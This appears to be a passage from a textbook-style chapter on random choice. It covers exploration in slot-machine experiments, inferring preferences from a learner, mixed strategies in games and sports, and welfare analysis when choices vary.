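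If people have a hidden ranking, thinking about the options should help them find it, and their answers should become more consistent. Halevy and colleagues note that Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of learning. But people who start without a ranking might also become consistent, by adopting a rule for hard cases and sticking to it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by testing whether people who think separately about the same question return to the answers they would have given before, or whether a chance event, such as which lottery appeared first, determines their final answers.

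## Exploration and noise in learning from experience

In most of the lottery experiments above, people could learn nothing useful by varying their answers, but in daily life they often have to try an option to find out what it is worth. Someone who has just moved to a city may have good reason to try a restaurant that looks worse than their favourite, because it might turn out to be better and they could then go back many times. They would not have this reason if they were leaving the next day.

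Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, people place extra value on options they know little about, so they try them on purpose. In random exploration, people's choices become more variable when there is more to gain from learning, so they try options that look worse by chance. Plain noise also makes people choose such options, but it occurs even when there is nothing to learn.

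### Information bonuses and Thompson sampling

Suppose a person is choosing between options a and b. A common model gives the probability of choosing a as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δm + A ΔI + s]/η)).

Here Δm is the person's estimate of a's value minus their estimate of b's. ΔI is 1 if they know less about a, −1 if they know less about b, and 0 if they know both equally well. A is the information bonus, s is any habit of favouring one side of the screen, and η is the amount of noise. When A and s are both zero, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/η. Directed exploration means a higher A when there is more to gain from learning, and random exploration means a higher η.

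William Thompson proposed another way to randomize in 1933. In Thompson sampling, the person draws one plausible value for each option from their beliefs about it, and takes the option with the higher draw. If the beliefs are normal distributions with means m and standard deviations d, the probability of choosing a is

Φ([m(a) − m(b)] / √(d(a)² + d(b)²)).

A person with no prior expectations plays two slot machines, a and b, whose payoffs vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. After two plays of each, machine a looks worse by 4 points. The standard deviation of the person's belief about each machine's average, d, is then 8/√2, or about 5.7 points. Thompson sampling and the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2 per point both pick machine a 31 per cent of the time. If the gap is still 4 points after 30 plays of each machine, Thompson sampling picks machine a only 3 per cent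 of the time, while the Boltzmann rule still picks it 31 per cent of the time.

The randomness in Thompson sampling comes from uncertainty about the options, so it fades as the person learns. It does not depend on how many choices are left, so someone who followed the rule exactly would explore just as much on their last night in the city as if they had weeks left. An option with the lower estimated value is never chosen more than half the time, however unfamiliar it is, whereas an information bonus can raise its share above half.

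### The Horizon Task

In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, which measures the bonus and the noise separately. A person plays many short games, each with two new slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays more on average, but the person does not know which.

1. For the first four plays, the computer tells the person which machine to use. They play either each machine twice (equal information) or one machine once and the other three times (unequal information).
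2. The person then makes either one free choice or six. They can see from the start how long the game will be.
3. The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games.

If people chose freely from the beginning, they would mostly play the machine that had paid well, so the less familiar machine would usually be the one that looked worse. The instructed plays remove this link between how familiar a machine is and how good it looks. They also give people the same kind of information in short and long games, which differ only in how many choices remain.

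In a short game, nothing the person learns from the free choice can help them later. If they choose the machine with the lower average payoff when they have equal information about both machines, researchers treat this as plain noise. When the information is unequal, favouring or avoiding the less familiar machine reflects their attitude to the unknown. Researchers count as exploration only the increase, from short to long games, in choices of the lower-paying or less familiar machine.

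| Component | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Plain noise | Choices of the lower-paying machine in short games, with equal information |
| Random exploration | The increase in those choices in long games |
| Directed exploration | The increase in choices of the less familiar machine in long games, with unequal information |

Both kinds of exploration appear reliably. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, combining earlier studies with a total of 1,392 people and 169,376 games. These people had a larger information bonus and more decision noise in long games than in short ones. With one set of parameters for everyone, the standard model correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of first free choices in short games and 73.2 per cent in long ones.

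An ideal player would change only the bonus. A player who knows both machines equally well can expect to learn the same amount from either, so they may as well choose the one that looks better. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore describes the increase in randomness as hard to explain, whereas theories of ideal play predict the increase in information seeking. But finding the ideal choice requires averaging over every way the game could continue, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, consider impossible for any brain. Adding some noise instead takes little computation and still leads people to try neglected options.

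Directed and random exploration seem to depend on partly different brain processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration.

### Imprecise learning

People may also pick the worse option because they miscalculated what each one is worth. Suppose someone thinks a machine is worth 50 points and it pays 60. They mean to move their estimate halfway, to 55, but if their learning is imprecise, they might end up at 57. They may then choose this machine over one worth 56, with no noise in the choice itself and no wish to explore. An analyst who assumes that people learn exactly will treat the choice as random.

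Mistakes in learning have longer-lasting effects than mistakes in choosing. A slip of the finger doesn't change the person's estimates, so it doesn't affect their next choice. But if they overestimate a machine by 2 points, 1 point of the error remains after the next update, so they are likely to favour the machine again. Analysts can use this difference to estimate the two kinds of noise separately from a long series of choices.

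In 2019, Charles Findling and colleagues studied choices between options whose payoffs changed over time. They concluded that when people chose the option with the lower estimated value, the cause was mostly imprecise learning. On their account, much of what earlier researchers had called exploration was people choosing the option they mistakenly believed was better.

Noise in learning and noise in choice can also change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that when payoffs were more likely to change unexpectedly, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. A model with a single noise parameter would not have separated these two changes.

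### Playing the same game twice

Some of the apparent noise may come from regular habits that the standard model leaves out, such as giving extra weight to the last payoff seen. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) looked for such habits by having people play each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them about the repeat. The instructed plays and their payoffs were identical, so a fixed habit would lead to the same first free choice both times.

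The analysis covered 65 students, who each played about 65 pairs of games. If the noise were independent in each game, a student who chose the lower-paying machine with probability p would switch between the two games of a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), the formula used earlier for repeated lotteries. The students switched less often than this, so some of their unexplained choices followed a pattern. But they did still switch, more often in long games than in short ones.

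To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson replaced the single noise term with two. One depends only on what the person saw in the instructed plays and is the same in both copies of a game, while the other is drawn afresh each time. The first accounted for 14.25 per cent of the variance of the noise, leaving about 86 per cent for the second. Wang and Wilson describe these figures as a lower bound on the predictable part and an upper bound on the random part, for two reasons:

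- The second term includes everything that differed between the two copies of a game. Where the person was looking, whether they were fidgeting and what had happened in earlier games could all affect a choice in a perfectly regular way, but the method would count their effects as random.
- The method underestimates the predictable part. When Wang and Wilson applied it to simulated choices, it recovered the size of the fresh noise accurately but only about 68 per cent of the standard deviation of the fixed part. Correcting for this would raise the predictable share from 14 to roughly 26 per cent.

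The 95 per cent interval for the predictable share runs from 4.9 to 28.8 per cent, so "at least 14 per cent" is a best estimate of the lower bound, and the true share could be lower. The random part also includes any imprecise learning that differs between the two copies. If a student averages the same four payoffs differently the second time, the error is treated as random noise in this model, even though it comes from learning rather than from the choice step.

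Luo and colleagues looked for hidden patterns by replacing the standard model with neural networks, which can learn much more complicated rules. If the extra variability in long games followed such a rule, the networks should have predicted choices in long games almost as well as in short ones.

| Comparison | Standard model, short and long games | Neural networks, short and long games |
|---|---|---|
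| Everyone together | 80.7% and 73.2% | 81.1% and 73.1% |
| Told who is playing | 79.9% and 73.7% | 81.9% and 75.9% |
| Each person's first game only | 88.1% and 76.7% | 82.8% and 75.3% |

Given each player's identity, the networks correctly predicted about two percentage points more choices in each kind of game, so the gap between short and long games stayed at about 6 points. In first games, the gap was 11.3 points for the standard model and 7.5 for the networks. Luo and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the networks found some structure in long games, but the networks were less accurate than the standard model in both kinds of game, and the gap narrowed only because they lost more accuracy in short games.

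Luo and colleagues also carried information over from earlier games, but long games remained harder to predict. These networks received only the instructed plays of earlier games, so they could not detect an effect of the person's own earlier choices and winnings. The results make it unlikely that the standard model is simply too crude for the data it receives. But as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, no model can capture a pattern that depends on something nobody measured, such as boredom or eye movements.

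### Is the extra variability chosen?

Wang and Wilson found that the fixed and fresh parts of the noise both grew in long games, and by about the same proportion. The simplest explanation is that people gave less weight to the payoffs. Suppose they multiply the payoff difference by some k below 1 and nothing else changes. They then choose a whenever

k Δm + A ΔI + s + n₁ + n₂ > 0,

where n₁ is the fixed noise and n₂ the fresh noise. Dividing by k does not affect the choice, and gives

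Δm + (A/k) ΔI + s/k + n₁/k + n₂/k > 0.

An analyst who measures everything in points will find that both kinds of noise have grown by a factor of 1/k. A positive information bonus appears to grow by the same factor, so a weaker response to payoffs can also look like more directed exploration.

Response times support this explanation. Feng and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to choices and response times in the Horizon Task. In long games, both the quality of the evidence and the amount people needed before deciding changed, but the change in quality had a much larger effect. So haste is not the main reason for the extra variability, although response times cannot show whether the evidence was weaker or noisier.

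People could give payoffs less weight on purpose, to make sure they try both machines. But the same change could happen without any intention to explore. Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is harder to work out in a long game, so people may make larger errors. People also know the game's length before they see any payoffs, and might attend less to the instructed plays when they expect to learn more later.

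Choices in long games become more predictable as the end approaches, as we would expect if people explore less when there is less time to use what they learn. But people also know more about the machines by then, and an obvious difference between the machines makes choices more consistent under any explanation. Luo and colleagues found that even the last choice in a long game was less predictable than the single choice in a short one, although neither has any future use. This doesn't necessarily count against deliberate control, because their network predicted all six choices from the instructed plays alone. It lacked the payoffs that the person had seen since, which made the last choice harder to predict.

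The difference in variability between short and long games was already present in people's first game, so they did not learn it through practice. People's variability adjusts to the length of the game, but the adjustment may be involuntary. Researchers could test whether people want the randomness by offering them a coin flip to decide the first free choice, as Agranov and Ortoleva did for choices between lotteries.

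### A mistaken value

Whether or not exploration is deliberate, it can mislead an observer who assumes that people choose what they value most. Suppose a learner has played a familiar machine three times, for an average of 52 points, and a new machine once, for 48 points. They use these results as their estimates, so they value the new machine 4 points lower. With one choice left, they add no information bonus and their noise level is η = 5. With six choices left, they may add an information bonus of 8 points to the new machine, choose more noisily, or do both.

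An analyst sees how often the learner picks the new machine, then applies the plain Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2, the right value for the short game.

| Situation | Bonus | η | Picks the new machine | Inferred value relative to the familiar machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice left | 0 | 5 | 31% | −4 |
| Six left, bonus only | 8 | 5 | 69% | +4 |
| Six left, extra noise only | 0 | 10 | 40% | −2 |
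| Six left, both | 8 | 10 | 60% | +2 |

The learner's estimates are the same in every row. With directed exploration alone, the analyst concludes that the new machine is worth 56 points to the learner instead of 48, an error equal to the bonus. Random exploration alone never reverses the inferred ranking, but it makes the learner seem to care half as much about the difference. Observing more first free choices in long games would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

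A single choice can also mislead. Suppose the analyst initially thinks the learner is equally likely to rate the new machine 4 points higher or 4 points lower. Under the plain Boltzmann rule, seeing the learner pick it once raises the probability of "higher" from 50 to 69 per cent. If the analyst allows for the 8-point bonus, the probability rises only to 57 per cent, because the learner would pick the new machine 92 per cent of the time if they rated it higher and 69 per cent of the time even if they rated it lower.

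Even a correct analysis shows only what the learner currently believes. One payoff of 48 is weak evidence about a machine whose payoffs vary by 8 points around their average, so the learner may soon change their mind.

### Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study this problem mathematically. Their example is a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which genres they like. The system has a record of the user's choices but not of how much the user enjoyed each film. It has to infer what the user will eventually value, and that inference depends on how the user learns.

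One possibility is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward the learner would have earned by always taking the best option, minus what they actually earned. A learner is "no-regret" if their average regret per choice shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows. Thompson sampling has this property in many standard problems.

An observer can find out what such a learner likes best by guessing each time that it is the last option they chose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the learner's own regret by at most 1. But the observer may never find out how the other options compare. Suppose a user picks thrillers every time. They might like thrillers and hate everything else, or they might like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. The user has no regret in either case, so the observer cannot tell from their choices which is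 true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can avoid this problem for no-regret learners in general.

The other possibility is a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule using estimated rewards that gradually approach the true ones. This person never stops choosing inferior options, and how often they choose each one shows how much worse it is. The observer can use the overall frequency p(a) with which the learner has chosen each option, and estimate its reward as

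ln p(a)/β + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every option and only fixes the zero point. Early choices based on poor estimates distort the frequencies at first, but later choices gradually outweigh them. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero.

The slot machines show how long this can take. Suppose the learner's original estimates were right, so the new machine really is worse by 4 points. The learner explores with an 8-point bonus for 20 choices and then stops, with η = 5 throughout. On average, an observer who uses all the choices would infer a gap of +4 points after 20 choices, −3.1 after 200 and −3.9 after 2,000. An observer who knew when the exploration ended could avoid the distortion by ignoring the first 20 choices.

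The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it is weak when the learner chooses some options very rarely. It also requires that the observer know β and that β stay constant during learning. The Horizon Task gives a reason to doubt that β stays constant, since the noise in people's choices there depends on how many choices they have left.

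## Randomizing against an opponent

In a contest, people may vary their choices because an opponent who can predict a move can exploit it. In *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, Konovalova and Pachur list competition among the uses of random behaviour and mention prey animals that move erratically to escape predators. In game theory, a plan that assigns probabilities to actions is called a mixed strategy.

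### Why predictable players lose

In matching pennies, one player (Row) chooses Top or Bottom while the other (Column) chooses Left or Right. Row wins if the choices are either Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and Column wins otherwise. In a version from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), the winner gets 80 cents and the loser 40.

If Row plays Top 70 per cent of the time, a Column who notices can always play Right and average 68 cents a round, leaving Row with 52. If Row plays Top half the time at random, both average 60 cents whatever Column does. Playing Top half the time protects Row only if the order is unpredictable. If Row strictly alternates, a Column who spots the pattern wins every round.

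To find the equilibrium of a two-by-two game, let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Suppose Row gets a from Top and Left, b from Top and Right, c from Bottom and Left, and d from Bottom and Right. Top is then worth qa + (1 − q)b to Row, and Bottom is worth qc + (1 − q)d. If one were worth more, Row would always play it and become predictable. In a mixed equilibrium the two are therefore equal, which gives

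q = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

If A, B, C and D are Column's payoffs in the same four cases, the same reasoning gives

p = (D − C) / [(A − B) + (D − C)].

At these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs.

### Raising one payoff

Suppose only Row's payoff from Top and Left changes, from 80 cents to X. The formulas give q = 40/X and p = ½, so only Column's behaviour should change. Goeree and Holt tried three values of X, with 25 people in each role playing each game once.

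| X | Equilibrium: Top, Left | What people did: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 cents | 50%, 12.5% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 cents | 50%, 91% | 8%, 80% |

Equilibrium frequencies would mislead an analyst who used them to infer what each player values. In the equilibrium of the 320-cent game, Left and Right are each worth 60 cents to Column, whose payoffs are the same in all three games, but Column plays Right 87.5 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, that frequency would imply that Right is worth ln 7, or about 1.95, more to Column than Left. The analyst would also conclude that Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom in every game, and would miss the fourfold increase in one of Row's prizes.

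Real players in the Row role did respond to their own payoffs. In the 320-cent game, nearly all of them played Top, and most people in the Column role played Right, as if they expected this. Given the choices people actually made, Row players earned an average of 85 cents from Top and 74 from Bottom, while Column players earned 78 from Right and 42 from Left. Most people in both roles therefore chose the action that paid better, but some did not.

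### Three tests of mixing

When people play a game many times, researchers can test their mixing in three ways:

- Frequencies: whether a player uses each action as often as the equilibrium requires.
- Payoffs: whether a player's actions earn the same on average. This is mainly a test of the opponent, whose mixing makes the payoffs equal.
- Independence: whether a player's choices are unrelated to what happened in earlier rounds.

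Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment shows why all three matter. Twenty-five pairs of people each played 105 rounds of a card game for 5 cents a round. In each round, both players chose an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. The first player won if both chose the Joker or if they chose two different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the Joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent.

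On average, first players chose the Joker 36 per cent of the time and second players 43 per cent, both close to the equilibrium rate of 40 per cent. But individual rates ranged from 16 to 72 per cent. Fourteen of the 50 people fell outside the range from 30 to 50 per cent, compared with the 2 or so expected if everyone had chosen the Joker with probability 0.4.

James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the hypothesis that the players followed the equilibrium. They found that many people's choices depended on earlier rounds. Overall win rates were weak evidence for the theory, because very different ways of playing can produce similar rates. The first player wins 40 per cent of rounds in equilibrium, but would win 44 per cent if both players chose all four cards equally often.

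Walker and Wooders retested the same data in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). The Joker and the other cards had significantly different win rates for 10 of the 50 people, though chance would produce only two or three such cases. Fifteen people's choices were not independent from one round to the next, and 13 of them switched between the Joker and the other cards too often for random play.

People also tend to switch too often when they try to write down a random sequence. They seem to expect even a short run of coin tosses to look balanced, so they avoid long streaks. In a 1992 study by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, some people played 150 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent, while others tried to imitate 150 tosses of a coin. The players produced sequences closer to random, though many of them still switched too often. Playing against an opponent gives people a reason to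 avoid patterns and something to think about besides what randomness should look like.

An opponent can exploit this fault. If someone playing matching pennies switches 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who always bets on a switch wins 60 per cent of the rounds.

### Tennis serves

Students in an experiment have little practice at being unpredictable, so Walker and Wooders turned to professional tennis. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to anticipate the direction. They illustrate the game with invented chances that the server wins the point:

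| | Receiver favours left | Receiver favours right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver favours left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 per cent of points whether serving left or right. In a real match, researchers cannot see which side the receiver is favouring, so they cannot calculate the equilibrium frequencies. They can still test whether the server wins equally often in both directions and whether the serves follow a pattern.

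Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves to the left or right in ten important men's tennis matches. They divided the serves in each match into four groups, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. Win rates differed significantly between left and right in only one of the 40 groups, and two would be expected by chance. But the players switched direction more often than they would have if they had chosen at random.

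Equal win rates in a sample of this size are only modest evidence of good mixing. In the example above, 42 per cent of such studies would have failed to detect receivers who favoured left only half the time instead of two-thirds of the time.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates did not differ detectably by serve direction, although the sample was large enough that the test would usually detect a difference as small as 65.4 versus 64.6 per cent. In women's matches, win rates were equal against higher-ranked receivers but not against lower-ranked ones. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men's faster serves make a receiver who randomizes badly easier to exploit, so fewer men with this weakness reach the top tournaments.

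Both men and women changed serve direction too often. The average correlation between one serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. These figures overstate the tendency a little, because random sequences of 30 serves have an average correlation of about −0.03. Higher-ranked men had less of a pattern in their serves than lower-ranked men.

Other researchers have questioned whether each serve can be treated as a separate game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) allow the success of a serve to depend on where the previous two went, since a server may hit a spot better after just hitting it, or a receiver may return a repeated serve better. Patterned sequences can then be part of an equilibrium. They also include serves aimed at the receiver's body. With these changes, they reject equal win probabilities for most of the elite players they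 studied. They calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing directions better, if Djokovic did not adapt. The lasting gain would therefore be smaller. They attribute most of the lost wins to servers' mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best servers in men's tennis from 2010 to 2015. Eight of them tended to save their more successful serves for points where they were in danger of losing the game. When these points are analyzed separately from the rest, win rates and serve frequencies together violate simple minimax theory, but most of the evidence disappears when all points are pooled. Saving a serve may be good strategy if receivers get used to serves they see often.

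### Penalty kicks and the laboratory

A football penalty is closer to a textbook game than a tennis point. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must pick a side before seeing where it is headed, and the outcome is decided at once. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Most kickers took only a few, so the researchers tested predictions that should hold even when different players are pooled. As predicted, kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there.

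Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties. Most kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the kicker's own left. Grouping kicks to the centre with the natural side gives these scoring rates:

| | Goalkeeper covers weaker side | Goalkeeper covers natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

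In equilibrium, kickers would choose their weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time and goalkeepers would cover it 42.0 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 40.0 and 42.3 per cent. Only two of the 22 kickers with at least 30 penalties scored at significantly different rates on the two sides.

Palacios-Huerta also found no pattern over time. Penalties are often weeks apart, so a kicker may feel less need to balance the last choice than a tennis player who served a minute ago. With only 30 kicks from a player, the test would also miss a correlation as small as the one in men's tennis. Kickers usually face different goalkeepers, too, so the equilibrium varies from kick to kick. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided this problem by having the same pairs of junior players face each other repeatedly, and the results were consistent with the theory.

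Experts in other sports do worse. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too little, and both switched too often between types of pitch or play. By a rough calculation, correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

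It is unclear whether professionals who randomize well in their own sport can do so elsewhere. In 2008 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional soccer players played close to equilibrium in the laboratory, both in O'Neill's card game and in a game based on penalty kicks, while students did not. In 2010 Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried similar games with American professional soccer players, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and students, and none of the four groups came close to equilibrium.

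John Wooders reanalysed the 2008 data and found that footballers who overused an action in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second. Their overall frequencies were therefore closer to equilibrium than independent random choices would have produced. The students fitted the theory better in this respect. This suggests that skill at randomizing on the pitch does not transfer reliably to an abstract game.

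### Deliberate mixing or private reasons

When Column plays the equilibrium strategy, Row earns the same from every mixture of Top and Bottom, so Row has no immediate reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions. Those proportions matter only because Column could exploit a different mixture.

Players may randomize on purpose so that an opponent cannot predict their choices. Switching more often than chance would produce fits this explanation, since people who try to be unpredictable tend to imitate chance badly. But players who vary their choices are not necessarily guarding against an opponent. In an experiment by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, students also varied their choices against past players, who could no longer react.

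John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that nobody needs to randomize, an idea called purification. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round for reasons only that player knows, such as a tennis player's sore shoulder. Each player picks the better action, but the choice looks random to an opponent who cannot see those reasons.

In the 320-cent game, suppose Row gets a private bonus for Top and Column gets one for Left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −e and +e cents, independently in every round. Row plays Top if the bonus outweighs any disadvantage in expected payoff, so for small differences

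p = ½ + (320q − 40)/2e.

In the same way, Column's probability of Left is

q = ½ + (40 − 80p)/2e.

With e = 1, solving the two equations gives p = 50.9 per cent and q = 12.5 per cent. Bonuses of at most one cent therefore produce almost exactly the mixed equilibrium, even though both players strictly prefer one option in nearly every round. But if a player's reasons for choosing stay the same for several rounds, an observant opponent can learn to predict the choices.

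### Errors in actions or in beliefs

With larger bonuses, the frequencies move away from the Nash equilibrium. At e = 10, Row plays Top 59 per cent of the time. The equations would be the same if the bonuses were errors, so this is additive random utility again, applied to a game. On the error reading it is an example of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player knows how often the opponent takes each action, and takes better-paying actions more often but not always. In the most common version, choices follow the Boltzmann rule applied to expected payoffs:

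p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[320q − 40])) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[40 − 80p])).

With payoffs measured in cents and β = 0.05, the solution has Row playing Top 82 per cent of the time and Column playing Left 22 per cent of the time. The large prize now makes Row play Top more often, as it did for real players. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) report in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that a quantal response model fits a variety of such games very well once it allows for risk aversion.

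*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) puts the noise in beliefs instead. In a noisy belief equilibrium, players always choose the best action given what they believe, but their beliefs vary around the opponent's true frequencies. As a simple approximation, suppose each player remembers five random past moves by the opponent and assumes they are typical. Row plays Top if he remembers at least one Left, because Top is better whenever the chance of Left is above one in eight. Column plays Left if she remembers at most two Tops. As a result, Row plays Top 67 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time, so noisy beliefs also make Row respond to the large prize.

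Friedman proves that within any one game of this kind, the general versions of the two theories allow exactly the same frequencies. In the 320-cent game, both predict that Row plays Top more than half the time and Column plays Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. Goeree and Holt observed 96 per cent Top and 16 per cent Left, which fits both theories.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number can separate them, because it makes errors in action more costly but does not change which action is best under a given belief. The table applies this to the two examples.

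| All payoffs multiplied by | Errors in actions: Top, Left | Errors in beliefs: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82%, 22% | 67%, 20% |
| 2 | 71%, 15% | 67%, 20% |
| 4 | 62%, 13% | 67%, 20% |

In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested whether the size of the payoffs affects play in asymmetric matching pennies and found no effect. Friedman reports that a model with noisy beliefs explains the main features of their data and predicts behaviour better than the standard quantal response model across games with different stakes. The two models do about equally well across games with similar stakes. Raising the stakes does change play in some other games, mostly when the increase is very large and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

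Dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, provide another test, much as dominated lotteries do for individual choice. Quantal response gives every action some chance of being chosen, including dominated ones. If only beliefs are noisy, people never take a dominated action, or an action that could be best only if the opponent took a dominated one. People sometimes take such actions in experiments, so Friedman adds a tremble, a small chance of choosing an action by mistake.

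Goeree and Holt's players may also have had beliefs that were wrong on average, not just noisy. Fitting both frequencies in the 320-cent game with the Boltzmann rule requires a β about six times as high for Row as for Column. If β was the same for both, Row players must have expected Column to choose Left about 35 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 16 per cent. They played only once, so they had no chance to correct their beliefs.

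Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people how they expected their opponents to play in a series of asymmetric games. Friedman and Ward needed noise in both actions and beliefs to explain people's choices. These beliefs were also biased, in different ways for the two player roles, although everyone had seen and played the same games.

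## Judging people's welfare when their choices vary

Suppose a canteen offers two lunches, x and y, and a regular customer picks x on 70 per cent of days and y on the other 30 per cent. The manager wants to do what is best for this customer and is considering three policies:

- leave the choice open
- always serve x
- let a random draw assign x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3.

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, this split implies a utility gap of 0.85 (0.847 before rounding). Let y have a utility of zero, and suppose one unit of utility is worth €1 to the customer. The value of each policy still depends on why the customer sometimes chooses y.

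### Three readings of the same choices

If the customer chooses y by mistake, an open choice is worth 0.7 × 0.847 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.59 a day, while always serving x is worth 0.85. The random draw is also worth 0.59 because it produces the same mixture of lunches as the customer's own choices.

If the customer's tastes change from day to day, they always pick the lunch they like better that day. An open choice is then worth the average of the higher total, u + ε. Let W be the sum of exp(βu) over the options. The chance that every total is at most v is exp(−W exp(−βv)), which is the distribution of a single random term shifted up by ln(W)/β. Here W = 7/3 + 1 = 10/3, so the shift is ln(10/3), or about 1.20. The average of a single random term, about 0.58, has to be added to the value of all three policies, since even an assigned lunch sometimes suits the customer's mood, so it drops out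 of the comparison. Without it, an open choice is worth 1.20, always serving x is worth 0.85, and the random draw is worth 0.59, since the draw ignores what the customer feels like eating.

If the customer likes mixing for its own sake, as in the entropy model, an open choice is worth the expected utility of 0.59 plus a bonus of 0.61 for the mixture, or 1.20. Always serving x brings no bonus and is worth 0.85. The random draw gives the customer the mixture they want, so it is also worth 1.20.

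| Why the customer sometimes picks y | Choice left open | Always x | 70/30 draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Passing taste | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Liking for the mixture | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

Serving only x therefore gains the customer about 25 cents a day if they make errors and costs them about 36 cents otherwise. More data on how often they choose each lunch would not help the manager decide. A manager who wants to maximize the expected benefit should take y off the menu only if the probability of error is above 0.36/(0.25 + 0.36), or roughly 59 per cent.

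The bottom-right figure assumes that the customer doesn't mind who makes the draw. Someone who enjoys varying their own choices might benefit much less from a mixture that the canteen imposes.

### Consumer surplus from random choices

Economists often calculate the benefit of a menu with the formula for passing tastes:

(1/β) ln Σ exp(βu(a)).

This is the log-sum. Dividing it by the utility of an extra euro converts it into money, provided that this utility does not change with income. Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, showed how to adapt the usual welfare methods to choices between separate options, including choices that follow logit or probit. They focused on the cost of taxes and the value of changes in quality.

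The log-sum works like ordinary consumer surplus, the area under a demand curve. A one-cent discount on x raises it by 0.7 cents, because customers buy x 70 per cent of the time. The discount also leads a few customers to switch from y to x. If the random term reflects passing tastes, they were almost indifferent that day, so switching brings them no further gain. If it is an error, they only seemed indifferent, and switching to x gains them the full 85 cents.

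This can change whether a tax appears to raise or lower welfare. Suppose the canteen adds a €1 tax to y, which cuts its share from 30 to about 14 per cent. The log-sum falls by 21 cents a day and the tax raises 14 cents, a net loss of 7 cents. But if choosing y is a mistake, the tax prevents about 16 mistakes in every 100 lunches. Each would have cost 85 cents, so the net gain is 14 cents a day.

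The log-sum also rises whenever an option is added to the menu, however bad that option is. Adding a lunch z with a utility of −1 raises it from 1.20 to 1.31. The increase makes sense if people choose z only on the days when they want it. If they choose it by mistake, about 10 per cent of the time, the average value of their lunch falls from 0.59 to 0.43.

Mistakes that people accept to save effort are a special case. In the effort version of the entropy model, choosing at random takes no effort, and the value of an open choice is the log-sum minus ln 2, or 0.51. A tax changes this value and the log-sum by the same amount, so the calculation for passing tastes gives the right answer about the tax. But it gives the wrong answer about serving only x, which is worth 0.85 and saves the customer the effort of choosing.

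### Ranking options only when choices never conflict

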